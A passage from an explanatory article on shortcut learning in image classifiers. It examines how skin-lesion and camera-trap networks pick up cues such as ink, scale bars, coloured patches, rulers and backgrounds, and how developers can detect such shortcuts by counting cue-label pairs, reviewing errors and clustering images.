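The second study, *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), tested measuring scales. The researchers digitally added each of six scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas, for a total of 910 images including the originals.

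Without a bar, the program flagged 20 melanomas and 13 nevi, for a sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 87.9%. Four of the six bars lowered the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. Each of those four raised the number of false alarms from 13 to at least 60, and one caused the program to flag all 107 nevi.

Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7%, with no significant change. There were only 23 melanomas, so each one accounted for more than four percentage points and a modest change would have gone unnoticed. The program missed at least one melanoma in every set of images, including the set with the worst bar, where it called every nevus malignant.

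That means the effect of a bar must have varied from lesion to lesion. If the bar had added the same amount to every score, a melanoma could only have ended up below all the nevi if it had started below all of them. But in the original images, the program flagged 20 melanomas and left 94 nevi below the threshold, so those melanomas all scored higher than those nevi. The AUCs also show that some bars changed the ranking. Two bars lowered the AUC significantly from its original 0.953, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is hardly better than chance.

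A scale bar can in principle help a classifier, because diameter is a real sign of melanoma and a photograph without a scale doesn't show it. A program that used the bars to measure lesions should have become more accurate, but the four bars that caused the false alarms made the classifier less accurate.

The scale-bar test isolates the cue better than the ink test because adding a bar digitally leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, whereas two photographs of the same mole can differ in lighting or focus as well as ink. But photographs of real ink on skin are closer to the images the program will process in a clinic, and a digital bar may look slightly unnatural.

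Both studies also tested the program on melanomas without the cue. It found 22 of 23 in the ink study and 20 of 23 in the scale-bar study, so it didn't need ink or a bar to recognise a melanoma. The danger in these experiments was false alarms, whereas the classifiers that relied on chest drains missed patients without drains.

The figures may not describe the version that a clinic uses today. The program in the ink study was trained on more than 120,000 images and the one in the scale-bar study on more than 150,000, so the product probably changed between the two tests. Doctors also use these classifiers outside specialist centres. Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, tested a market-approved one in primary care clinics across Australia. Such tests could check for these problems in ordinary photographs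 if the researchers recorded which photographs contained ink or a scale.

### What was in the program's training images?

Adding a cue to an image can show that a classifier responds to it, but not why. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the program may have linked ink to melanoma because ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training. The study's abstract does not give the number of marked images in either class.

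Very different training sets could have led to the same false alarms. Here are three invented ones, each with 10,000 melanomas and 100,000 nevi:

| | Melanomas with ink | Melanomas without ink | Nevi with ink | Nevi without ink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink commoner on melanomas | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Ink only on melanomas | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| No ink at all | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

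If ink was more common on melanomas but not exclusive to them, the developers already had 1,000 marked nevi they could have used to discover the problem. Those nevi wouldn't necessarily have stopped the network from learning the shortcut, because half of the inked images in this example show a melanoma, compared with about 8% of the others. Accurate probabilities would therefore still be higher for marked lesions, as they were for drained patients in Kina and Petersen's data.

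If ink appeared only on melanomas, the training images contained no counterexamples to the link between ink and cancer. Held-out images from the same collection would have lacked them too, so the developers would have needed to find or make photographs of inked nevi.

A network trained on images without ink might also respond to it. Dermatologists treat a blue-white veil, a bluish haze over part of a lesion, as a warning sign, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses it as an example of a suspicious colour. Purple ink could look similar enough to raise the melanoma score. The network would then have learned a real sign of melanoma and misapplied it to ink. That would be a serious fault in a product, but it wouldn't be a shortcut in the sense used here, because ink never accompanied the class in training.

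The experiment is evidence against a training set in which ink appeared often, and equally often on melanomas and nevi. With such a set, the network would have gained nothing by treating ink as a sign of cancer, and it would have had many chances to learn that it isn't one.

The same uncertainty applies to the scale bars. Some makers' bars may have appeared beside melanomas in the program's training images, or the program may have treated the lines of an unfamiliar bar as part of a lesion. Two of the six bars had no significant effect on specificity, which fits either explanation.

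FotoFinder could narrow this down by checking only 300 melanomas and 300 nevi, chosen at random from its training images, for ink. If the training images resembled the first row of the table, about 30 of the melanomas and three of the nevi would be marked. If neither sample contained ink, the company would know with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of each class was marked. The training set could still contain a few hundred marked images, but Winkler and colleagues' explanation would be less likely.

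### Coloured patches beside benign lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large collection of skin images, so outsiders can count the cues in it. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 ISIC images with a certain diagnosis, 19,372 of them benign and 2,282 malignant. They report that about half of the benign images show a colourful patch, which they also call a band-aid, and that none of the malignant images do:

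| | Patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | about 9,700 | about 9,700 |
| Malignant | 0 | 2,282 |

About 9,700 benign lesions have no patch, so a network can't classify every image correctly by treating a missing patch as a sign of cancer. But no malignant lesion has a patch, so the data contains no counterexample to the rule that a lesion with a patch is benign, whatever it looks like. A network that learned this rule could classify an obvious melanoma as benign because there was a patch next to it.

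Chance can't plausibly explain why none of the 2,282 malignant images contains a patch. If even 1% of malignant lesions had been photographed with one, the probability of finding none would be about one in ten billion. This assumes that somebody looked at all the malignant images. Rieger and colleagues don't describe such a check, but one person could do it in a few days.

A classifier could reach an AUC of 0.75 using the patch alone. If it labelled lesions with a patch benign and all others malignant, it would correctly classify every cancer and half of the benign lesions.

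Rieger and colleagues trained a standard network on these images and found on heat maps that it looked at the patches. They then tried to train the network to ignore them. A program divided each image into segments and marked those whose colour differed strongly from what the researchers considered a typical Caucasian skin tone. During training, they added a penalty whenever a marked segment influenced the prediction:

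total error = prediction error + *λ* × explanation error

The explanation error measures how far the influence of the patch is from zero, and *λ* sets how much that matters compared with getting the diagnosis right. For comparison, they trained another standard network after removing every image with a patch. Each AUC is an average over three runs:

| Training | AUC on test images without patches | AUC on all test images |
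|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, patched images removed | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The network trained without any patched images improved almost as much as the standard network when scored on all the images, from 0.88 to 0.93, even though it had no opportunity to learn that patches go with benign lesions. The standard network's higher score on all the images is therefore not clear evidence of a shortcut, although a shortcut could produce the same pattern, since the patches help only when they are present.

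If half of the benign test images have patches, the size of the effect can be estimated, because the overall AUC is then the average of the AUC for cancers against benign lesions without patches and the AUC for cancers against benign lesions with them. For the standard network, the AUC against lesions with patches is 2 × 0.93 − 0.87 = 0.99. For the network that never saw a patch in training, it is 2 × 0.93 − 0.88 = 0.98. Rounding alone could account for the difference between the two networks.

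The F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, lead to the same conclusion. None of the patched images shows a cancer, so including them in the test can lower F1 only by adding false alarms. F1 stayed at 0.56 for the standard network and fell from 0.59 to 0.58 for the one trained without patches, so both evidently raised few false alarms on the patched images.

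The patched lesions therefore seem easy to recognise as benign for some reason besides the patch. They may come from younger patients, a different camera or a clinic that photographed only harmless moles. Any of these could be a second shortcut, which removing or covering the patches would not eliminate.

These results don't show that the standard network was safe, and the heat maps suggest, but don't prove, that it used the patches. The penalty also raised the AUC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89. The gain is small, but the results varied little between runs, so the standard network may have learned slightly less about the lesions because of the patches.

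Neither AUC in the table shows whether a network would miss a malignant lesion with a patch, which is the most important error. The test images came from the same collection, so they included no such lesions. Adding patches to images of cancers, as the Heidelberg researchers added scale bars to images of nevi, would test for this error directly.

### Rulers in the same collection

The same ISIC images also contain rulers. In what they call a very rough count, Rieger and colleagues found some kind of measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Applied to the whole dataset, these shares give approximately:

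| | Ruler | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 300 | 1,990 |
| Benign | 970 | 18,400 |

This correlation has many counterexamples, both benign lesions with a ruler and malignant lesions without one. About three-quarters of the images with a ruler show a benign lesion. A rule that used only the ruler to predict malignancy would have a sensitivity of 13%, a specificity of 95% and an AUC of 0.54, far below the 0.75 for patches.

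Rieger and colleagues nevertheless concluded from heat maps that their networks had learned to use rulers as a sign of cancer. The class weighting makes this less surprising. Cancers make up only about a tenth of the images, so to stop the network from neglecting them, the researchers gave both classes equal total weight in training. Each malignant image therefore counted about 8.5 times as much as a benign one, which reduced the influence of the 970 benign lesions with rulers. In the raw data, 23% of the images with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10% of those without. After the weighting, the shares are 72% and 48%.

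The network with the patch penalty had learned to use rulers too. The penalty applied only to segments that the researchers had marked as patches, so it didn't discourage the network from using other shortcuts in the same images.

The count needs checking because Rieger and colleagues don't say how many images they looked at. If they looked at 100 of each class, 13 rulers against five in the benign images would be only borderline evidence of a difference. It is safer to conclude that counterexamples exist, because five rulers in 100 benign images would be compatible with a true share as low as 1.6%, which still implies about 300 benign lesions with a ruler in the full set.

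The more recent *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* examined a skin-lesion network by matching its internal units to descriptions such as "ruler", "band-aid", "hair" and "skin marking". One unit responded to measurement scales, and the network used it slightly more for melanoma. Another responded to blue band-aids, and the network used it strongly for the category "other". This is consistent with the ISIC counts, in which patches are strongly associated with the absence of cancer and rulers are weakly associated with its presence. The analysis shows which features a network uses, but someone would still have to count how often each occurs with each diagnosis.

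The network also relied strongly on a unit that responds to red skin when predicting "other". The analysis treats redness as spurious, but some skin diseases make the skin red, so whether redness is a shortcut depends on which diagnoses "other" includes.

### Would another collection reveal the problem?

Developers often test a classifier on images from a different source than its training data. *What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, recommends caution about networks trained and tested on the same dataset. It cites a network trained on nearly 20,000 images, with a reported AUC of 0.91. When other researchers tested this network on 100 lesions from ISIC, it correctly diagnosed only 29. The review infers that the AUC must have been far lower on those images, but an AUC and a count of correct diagnoses aren't directly comparable, because the count also depends on how many diseases the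 network has to choose from.

Such a drop shows that a network doesn't generalise, but it doesn't identify a cue. A test elsewhere can also miss a shortcut. If a clinic never puts patches on the skin, a network trained on ISIC may perform close to the AUC of 0.87 for images without them. The shortcut would cause missed cancers only at a clinic that used patches beside suspicious lesions. A useful outside test therefore has to include the cue on lesions of both classes.

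### What is known for each cue

| Cue and training data | Were there conflicting examples? | Could they have exposed a shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers, Stanford | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ink, Moleanalyzer-Pro | Unknown | Unknown |
| Scale bars, Moleanalyzer-Pro | Unknown | Unknown |
| Patches, ISIC | Only benign lesions without a patch | They can't reveal cancers missed because of a patch |
| Rulers, ISIC | Both kinds, by a rough count | Yes, once someone labels the rulers |

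The missing labels for rulers in ISIC would be easy to obtain. If a developer held out a tenth of the images for testing, the test set would contain about 97 benign lesions with a ruler. If the network wrongly flagged 40% of these and 20% of the other benign lesions, the difference would be about four times its standard error, making it clearly distinguishable from chance.

A detector could help find the rulers. The 2016 study of scale detection used a Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines, to measure the spacing of a ruler's marks. *GraphDerm* (2025) trained a network to detect rulers and millimetre marks that the researchers had designed and embedded in synthetic skin images. They knew which images contained a ruler, so nobody had to label any by hand. But real photographs contain makes of ruler that the researchers didn't draw, and some show only a corner of the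 ruler. Rulers are rare in the benign images, so, as with chest drains, a person should check every image that the detector flags.

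## Backgrounds in wildlife and animal photographs

In a wildlife photograph, the cue can be almost everything except the animal, whereas a ruler or coloured patch covers only a small part of a skin photograph. Biologists monitor wild animals with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect movement or heat. According to *Caltech Camera Traps (CCT)*, the web page for a large collection of such pictures, each trigger starts a burst of about one picture per second, and wind or rising heat can set off a camera when no animal is there. Biologists collect the memory cards once a month, and experts sort the pictures by species, though a classifier could do much of that sorting.

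A wildlife camera may stand in the same spot for months, so its pictures all show the same rocks and bushes, and they tend to show the same animals. A camera beside a stream might record raccoons every night and never a bobcat. A network can learn to recognise the spot and guess the animal that usually turns up there. This shortcut fails when biologists move the camera or when a species appears somewhere for the first time, and pictures of that species may be the ones they most want to find.

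### Familiar and new locations

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measured how much worse research networks do at locations absent from their training data. It used 57,864 camera-trap pictures from 20 locations in the southwestern United States. Nine locations, chosen at random, served only for testing, and one more served for adjusting the networks' settings. At the other ten, pictures from even-numbered days served for training and adjustment, and those from odd-numbered days served for testing. This gave 13,553 training pictures, 15,827 test pictures from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones.

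Splitting the pictures by day is stricter than splitting them at random, because a random split would put nearly identical frames from the same burst in both the training and test sets. But the odd-day pictures still have the same backgrounds as the even-day ones.

The researchers trained one network on whole pictures and another on pictures cropped to a box around the animal. Each had to choose among 15 kinds of animal. These were the shares of pictures they got wrong:

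| | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The first network misclassified about one picture in five at familiar locations and two in five at new ones. A developer who tested only at familiar locations would have missed this increase. The 23,275 pictures come from only nine places, so the result is less precise than it would be with that many independent pictures. If accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points from one camera to another, the 22-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points. The gap would still be too large to attribute to chance.

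It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the background. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera-trap models for British wildlife, attributes the gap largely to networks exploiting the repeated backgrounds. Cropping out most of the background cut the gap from 22 points to 11, which offers some support for this explanation. But cropping also makes a small, distant animal fill more of the picture, which could itself help at a new location. Even with cropping, the error rate more than doubled at new locations.

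Some background remains inside the box, and locations also differ in other ways. The WILDS website, which describes a later test of the same problem, lists differences in lighting, camera angle, vegetation, colour and how often each animal appears. If the nine new locations had more of the animals that are hard to recognise, the error rate would rise even without a shortcut.

The familiar locations allow a more direct test. Coyotes might be common at one training camera and rare at another. A network that relies on location should miss more coyotes where they are rare and mistake them for the animal that usually visits that camera. If the mistakes were unrelated to which animals are common at each camera, the background would be a less likely explanation. Researchers could check this with the 15,827 test pictures from familiar locations, without training a new network.

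### Counting animals by location

The Caltech metadata lists the animal, location and burst for every picture, much as a combined X-ray archive records the hospital. LILA BC's *The Labeled Information Library of Alexandria*, a public repository of wildlife data, also provides the 3 megabytes of files that divide the 20 locations into training and test sets. A short program could count how often each animal appears at each location.

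Beery and colleagues published these counts only as a chart. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), which reused the pictures, lists 16 categories. A table of those categories across the ten training locations has 160 cells, with an average of 85 pictures per cell. Many cells could still be empty since, according to the Caltech page, each location has its own distribution of animals.

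A smaller, invented table shows what to look for in the real one:

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Location 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobcat | 240 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coyote | 20 | 140 | 150 | 0 | 90 |
| Opossum | 0 | 0 | 50 | 300 | 50 |
| Raccoon | 40 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Eight of the 20 cells are empty. Guessing the most common species at each location, without looking at the animal, gives the right answer for 920 of the 1,300 pictures, or 71%. Always guessing the most common species overall gives the right answer for 31%. The location rule would do about equally well on held-out pictures from the same five cameras, but it would provide no basis for a guess at a sixth.

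For any one species, a developer can turn this into a four-cell table by choosing which locations count as the cue. For bobcats, the two conflicting cells come out as follows:

| Cue | Bobcats without the cue | Other animals with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Location 2 | 240 | 140 |
| Location 1 or 2 | 0 | 200 |

Each location has plenty of counterexamples of both kinds when considered alone. The 60 bobcats at location 2 contradict the rule "bobcats live at location 1", and the 20 coyotes and 40 raccoons at location 1 contradict the rule "everything at location 1 is a bobcat". But the correlation is one-sided when the two locations are considered together, because they include every bobcat in the data. The rule "a bobcat shape in front of one of these two backgrounds means bobcat" therefore fits all 1,300 pictures, and a network that learned it would miss bobcats everywhere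 else.

Opossums are the only animals that appear at location 4, so nothing in the data contradicts the rule that every animal there is an opossum. A photograph of a coyote at that location would test whether a classifier relies on this rule.

Having many locations is different from having a single yes-or-no cue such as a chest drain. A hospital archive can contain patients with and without a drain. But a developer can always group all the places where a species was photographed into one cue, and then no training picture shows the species without that cue. Even a species recorded at all ten training locations was never recorded at an eleventh. More pictures from the same cameras can't fill this gap. Adding cameras can't fill it completely either, but it makes the location rule harder to learn, because the network would have to memorise more backgrounds while the animal's appearance stays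 much the same.

Empty pictures are another source of counterexamples. LILA BC estimates that about 70% of the pictures in the full Caltech collection, which covers 140 locations, show no animal. Each one shows a camera's background without any of the species recorded there. Such pictures contradict the rule that a certain background alone means bobcat, but not the rule that any animal in front of that background is a bobcat. The networks in the table of error rates had only animals to choose from, so they could not have learned from empty pictures that even the first rule is false.

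The number of pictures overstates how much evidence a cell contains, as with repeated X-rays of one patient. One raccoon that lingers in front of a camera can produce dozens of frames, so it is better to count bursts or separate nights than pictures.

*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes a reduced version of the Caltech data with only the four locations that have the most pictures. It has 24,788 pictures in ten classes, an average of 620 for each of the 40 pairs of location and class. Choosing the locations with the most pictures increases the number for most pairs, but a location that bobcats avoid will still have few or no pictures of them.

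### The cow on the beach

The first figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* shows three photographs of cows with the labels that Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, gave them. Clarifai labeled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a photograph of cows on a beach, its five most confident labels described the scene and included no animal. For another beach photograph, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow".

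These results come from a product, but they cover only three pictures, so they can't show how often it missed cows on beaches. The figure also lists only the top five labels. The service labels scenes as well as objects, so "cow" may have come sixth, behind labels such as "water", "beach" and "seashore" with higher confidence scores. That would be a less serious error than failing to recognise the animal at all.

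The photographs also differ in more than their backgrounds. A cow can be harder to recognise because it is smaller in the picture or partly hidden. Pasting each of a few dozen cows into both a pasture and a beach scene would isolate the effect of the background, as adding digital scale bars to images of moles isolated the effect of the scale bars.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* does not describe the photographs that Clarifai used for training. They may have included no cows on beaches, or a few hundred among many more in fields. They also may or may not have included many pastures without cows, which would have made the service less likely to report a cow wherever it found grass. It is therefore unknown whether the training data could have exposed the problem, as with the ink and scale bars in Moleanalyzer-Pro.

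### Wolves, huskies and snow

Unlike the cow photographs, which came from a working service, the wolf and husky example in *Why Should I Trust You?* came from a classifier that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin made bad on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. Both conflicting cells were therefore empty, so the example demonstrates complete correlation. People often describe it as a working wolf classifier that researchers were surprised to find had learned to detect snow.

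The classifier's design also made it more likely to rely on snow. It was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and its inputs came from an early layer of an existing image network. Early layers respond mostly to simple features such as edges and patches of colour, which make it easy to detect a bright area at the bottom of a picture but hard to detect the shape of a wolf's muzzle. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

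In a very small collection, every wolf might appear on snow and every husky off it by chance. In a large one, a complete correlation is more likely to come from how someone chose or combined the pictures, as with the early COVID-19 data. Suppose 90% of all wolf photographs show snow and 90% of husky photographs don't. The probability that 20 randomly chosen photographs contain no counterexample is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 200 photographs, it is less than one in a billion.

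Ribeiro and colleagues built the classifier to find out whether people would notice the problem. They showed 27 graduate students explanations that marked the parts of each picture that led to the prediction. Afterward, the number of students who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority vote whether each student had mentioned snow.

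After seeing the explanations, two students did not mention snow and three still trusted the classifier, so at least one of those three had mentioned snow without concluding that the classifier was unreliable.

The same students answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway, particularly since being asked again suggests there is something to find. The rise from 12 to 25 is probably too large for a second look alone to explain, but the study doesn't show how much of it the explanations caused.

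### iWildCam and the WILDS benchmark

The Caltech pictures also became the basis of a competition, iWildCam. In 2018, contestants had to say only whether a picture contained an animal, and all the test pictures came from locations missing from the training data. In later editions, they had to identify the species. *WILDS* (2020), a set of tests of how well classifiers handle data from new sources, includes a version of the 2020 edition with 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries. The training set has 129,809 pictures from 243 of the cameras. Another 32 cameras are for validation, and the remaining 48 are for testing.

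With 182 species and 243 training cameras, there are 44,226 possible pairs of species and camera, with an average of fewer than three pictures per pair. Most pairs almost certainly have no pictures, because few wild species live in all the countries where the cameras stood. The WILDS paper describes the repeated backgrounds and the animals that regularly appear at each camera as a strong implicit signal.

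A standard network scored 47.0 on new pictures from the training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new cameras. These are macro F1 scores out of 100, which count every species equally, however rare. Mistakes in the labels lower both scores. For example, some ecologists label every photo in a burst with the animal's name, even those taken after it left. But such mistakes occur equally in both tests, so they don't explain the difference.

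The 16-point gap confirms the Caltech result with far more cameras. As with Caltech, the gap can't be attributed to background alone, because the new cameras also differ from the old ones in lighting, angle and local species. The scores are now out of date, since they reflect what a standard network could do in 2020.

### Current models

Much current software uses MegaDetector to find the animals in each picture and discard empty frames, then a second network to name the species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* calls this detection step the standard first stage and says that finding an animal carries over to new places more easily than naming it. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* had earlier found that performance at new locations was poor, especially for classification. Separating the tasks also lets the second network work on a crop that shows less of the background.

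Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, tested BioCLIP 2, a large network trained on biological images and text that can name more than 800,000 species. They used 546 cameras from 17 collections and gave the network no labelled pictures from any of the sites to train on. It compares a picture with the name of each candidate species and picks the closest match. Its accuracy, averaged over species, varied widely between cameras:

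| Accuracy without training at the site | Cameras |
|---|---|
| Above 90% | 161 |
| 50–80% | 162 |
| All others | 223 |

The test was easier than an ordinary deployment. The researchers gave the network a list of the species at each camera, so it did not have to choose among all 800,000. They also kept only pictures with a single species and a MegaDetector detection above 80% confidence, which probably removed many dark or blurred ones. The scores between 50% and 80% at 162 cameras are therefore worrying. But a biologist could use the network almost as it is at the 161 cameras where it did best. Jeon and colleagues list as an open question how to predict which group a new camera will fall into.

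Poor accuracy at those cameras isn't evidence that BioCLIP 2 uses location as a shortcut. It received no labels from the sites during the test, so it couldn't learn there which species go with which background. It could have learned in earlier training that some animals appear mostly on grass or in snow, but small or badly lit animals would also lower accuracy. Jeon and colleagues enlarged MegaDetector's boxes by 50% to keep some background. Repeating the test with tighter boxes would show whether that background helps or hurts accuracy.

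Training the network further on labelled pictures from the camera in question, the obvious remedy, can make it less accurate. Jeon and colleagues trained on all the pictures up to a given date and tested on the next period, usually a month. Across 20 cameras, average accuracy fell from 75.8% without such training to 53.2% with it. Accuracy dropped for every camera, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%.

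They identify two causes. The first is that some animals rarely or never appear in the early months, so the network learns to favour the common ones. The second is that both the background and the mix of animals change over time. This means that time can act as a cue even at a single camera. If deer come in summer and foxes in winter, the network can learn to associate green leaves with deer and bare branches with foxes. The counterexamples are pictures of deer in winter and foxes in summer, and a developer with only one year of pictures may have none. To count them, the developer would have to divide each location's column in the table by month or season, which would leave even more cells empty.

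A more careful method, which adjusted only a small part of the network and gave rare species more weight in training, raised the average to 82.2%. Accuracy was higher than without site training at 15 of the 20 cameras and lower at the other five. Jeon and colleagues still found a gap between this method and a network trained on pictures from all periods, including later ones. Weighting can make better use of a few winter pictures of deer, but it can't make up for having none because the camera hasn't photographed any deer yet.

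Researchers still use the older pictures too. *WildIng* (2026) presents a model meant to cope with new regions and evaluates it on the Caltech pictures and a collection from the Serengeti in Tanzania. Moving between savanna and American semi-desert changes the animals as well as the scenery, so even more factors affect the score than when a camera moves within one region.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* cites an evaluation of existing camera-trap platforms on users' own pictures. The platforms generally found a low to moderate share of each species, and the evaluation concluded that most users would still have to check the results. Checking is harder when a system sends alerts in real time. TrailGuard AI, for example, looks for tigers and people on a processor inside the camera and sends a notification about 30 seconds after the trigger, according to *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*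 (2026). That paper argues that a model needs testing at unseen sites, rather than on a random share of old pictures, before anyone relies on it in the field. For a tiger alarm, those tests should include tigers in places where the training cameras never recorded one, because a missed tiger produces no alert for anyone to check.

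## How to find a shortcut nobody has named

A developer has to know the cue to fill in a four-cell table. Zech and colleagues knew it because their records named the hospital each X-ray came from. More often the counterexamples exist, but nobody has labelled the cue or even thought of it. The developer then has to find a group of images that the classifier handles badly and work out what they have in common before filling in the table. A person can look through the images the classifier gets wrong, a program can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates, or a developer can collect the training images that a briefly trained network gets wrong.

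### Reading the errors

The simplest search starts with the classifier's errors on held-out images. The developer separates the misses from the false alarms, because each group contains a different kind of counterexample. Someone then looks through a sample of each group for a recurring feature, as the radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did.

Anyone looking for a shortcut should compare the errors with correctly classified images of the same class. Suppose 1,000 held-out X-rays show a pneumothorax, 200 of them without a chest drain, and a network misses 15% of the cases with a drain and half of those without. It misses 220 cases, of which 100 (45%) have no drain. On its own, that figure would look unremarkable, since more than half of the misses show a drain. But only 100 of the 780 cases the network recognises (13%) lack one. In a sample of 20 images from each group, about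 nine of the misses and two or three of the recognised cases would have no drain.

This works much less well when counterexamples are rare. If only ten of the 1,000 patients had no drain and the miss rates stayed the same, about five of the roughly 154 misses would be undrained cases. Someone who read 30 misses would see about one of them and have no reason to remember it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues raise this concern about rare but clinically important subsets, and add that a reader may not recognise a pattern even when it is there.

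In the alternative they describe, an expert lists the important subgroups in advance and labels them all in the test set. This can find a small subgroup that someone reviewing errors would overlook, but it misses any that the expert left off the list. A radiologist who had listed types of pneumothorax by size and position could have labelled every image without recording the drains.

### Errors that have nothing to do with a shortcut

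A list of errors also contains images with wrong labels. Take 10,000 images, of which 100 conflict with a shortcut and 300 others are mislabelled. The classifier's answer differs from the recorded label on 80 of the conflicting images and 270 of the mislabelled ones, and for simplicity it gets everything else right:

| | Images | Counted as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 100 | 80 |
| Mislabelled | 300 | 270 |
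| All others | 9,600 | 0 |

Only 80 of the 350 errors, or 23%, point to the shortcut. In the other 270, the label was wrong, and because there are only two classes, the classifier's answer was right.

A person would still need to read only about 44 errors to find ten conflicting images, compared with about 1,000 random images. But they would have to diagnose each image again to know which errors to set aside. At a minute or two per X-ray, a radiologist would need six to twelve hours for all 350.

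Wrong labels can also look like a shortcut. If an NIH image of a healthy patient without a drain is wrongly labeled as pneumothorax, a network that correctly classifies the lung as healthy will appear to have missed an undrained pneumothorax. Some of the gap between drained and undrained cases in NIH-CXR14 could come from such errors. CheXNet's gap was smaller on Graf and colleagues' images with checked labels, 0.10 instead of 0.17, though that was a different and smaller set.

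Label errors can be concentrated in one subgroup, as in MURA, a collection of bone X-rays labeled only as normal or abnormal. A radiologist's review found that 92% of the images with a fracture were labeled abnormal, but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on these labels and measured an AUC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as screws, and 0.76 for degenerative disease. An audit would quickly find that the network does badly on degenerative disease, but the likely causes are the inconsistent labels and the faint signs of the disease, so looking for a misleading cue would be a waste of time.

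Some images are hard. A hip-fracture network that the same researchers examined had a sensitivity of 98.1% over 643 fractures but 90.0% for the 38 that a radiologist had described as subtle. People find subtle fractures difficult too. An error is more suspicious when the image looks easy, like an obvious cow on a beach, but judging this requires a reader who knows what should be easy.

### Grouping similar images by program

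A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, then uses that list to make its prediction. If the network relies on a cue, the list must contain some information about it. A program can group images with similar lists without needing a description of what distinguishes the groups.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this with k-means, a standard clustering method. It places *k* centres among the lists of numbers, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers ran it on the test images of a single class, such as pneumothorax, with *k* set to 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each *k*, they took the two clusters whose error rates differed most, ignoring any with 100 images or fewer. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

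To see whether the clusters matched subgroups they already knew about, they compared the share of each subgroup in the two clusters:

| Subgroup | High-error cluster | Low-error cluster | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain, among pneumothoraces | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Hardware, among abnormal bone X-rays | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Degenerative disease, among abnormal bone X-rays | 12% | 8% | 43% |

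The drain result is strong. In ten images from each pneumothorax cluster, a reader would expect to see a drain in about two from the high-error cluster and eight from the low-error one, even if nobody had labeled drains first. But the researchers already knew to look for drains, so the test doesn't show that a reader who had never heard of the problem would name the drain rather than another difference between the clusters.

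On the bone X-rays, the two clusters hardly differed in either subgroup. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the class but no more than 12% of either cluster, so if these figures describe the same images, most degenerative cases must have been in clusters the procedure discarded. The rule for choosing the final pair may be part of the cause, since it ranks distant clusters above those with the largest difference in error rate. A developer would do better to inspect every cluster with a high error rate.

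The minimum cluster size is another reason a shortcut can be missed, because a cluster of more than 100 images can't isolate 25 counterexamples. But lowering the minimum adds clusters that have low accuracy only by chance. If a classifier is 90% accurate on every kind of image and a program divides the test images into 15 groups of ten, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one group has an accuracy of 70% or less. With 15 groups of 100, the lowest accuracy would typically be around 85%. Researchers can correct for this by finding the groups in one set of images and measuring the error rate in another.

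Clustering one class also finds only one kind of counterexample. The pneumothorax clusters could reveal undrained patients whom the network missed. Finding healthy patients whose drains caused false alarms would require clustering the images without pneumothorax as well.

### Slice discovery

Researchers call more elaborate versions of this search "slice discovery", where a slice is a group of similar images on which a classifier does unusually well or badly. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used it to investigate why chest X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women. The slices and earlier work led the researchers to suspect chest drains. They found that a pneumothorax classifier gave higher scores when a drain was present, in both sexes, in each dataset, and in patients with and without a pneumothorax. The higher scores in patients without a pneumothorax help to distinguish a shortcut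 from a hard subgroup, because they would not be expected if cases without drains were merely harder to see.

The researchers then compared performance on men and women in CheXpert twice. The difference was significant with the natural distribution of drains (*p* < 0.001), but not after they balanced the test set by drain (*p* > 0.1). This suggests that drains caused much of the gap between the sexes, though a non-significant result doesn't rule out a remaining gap. Auditors who checked only sex, the recorded attribute, would have misidentified the problem.

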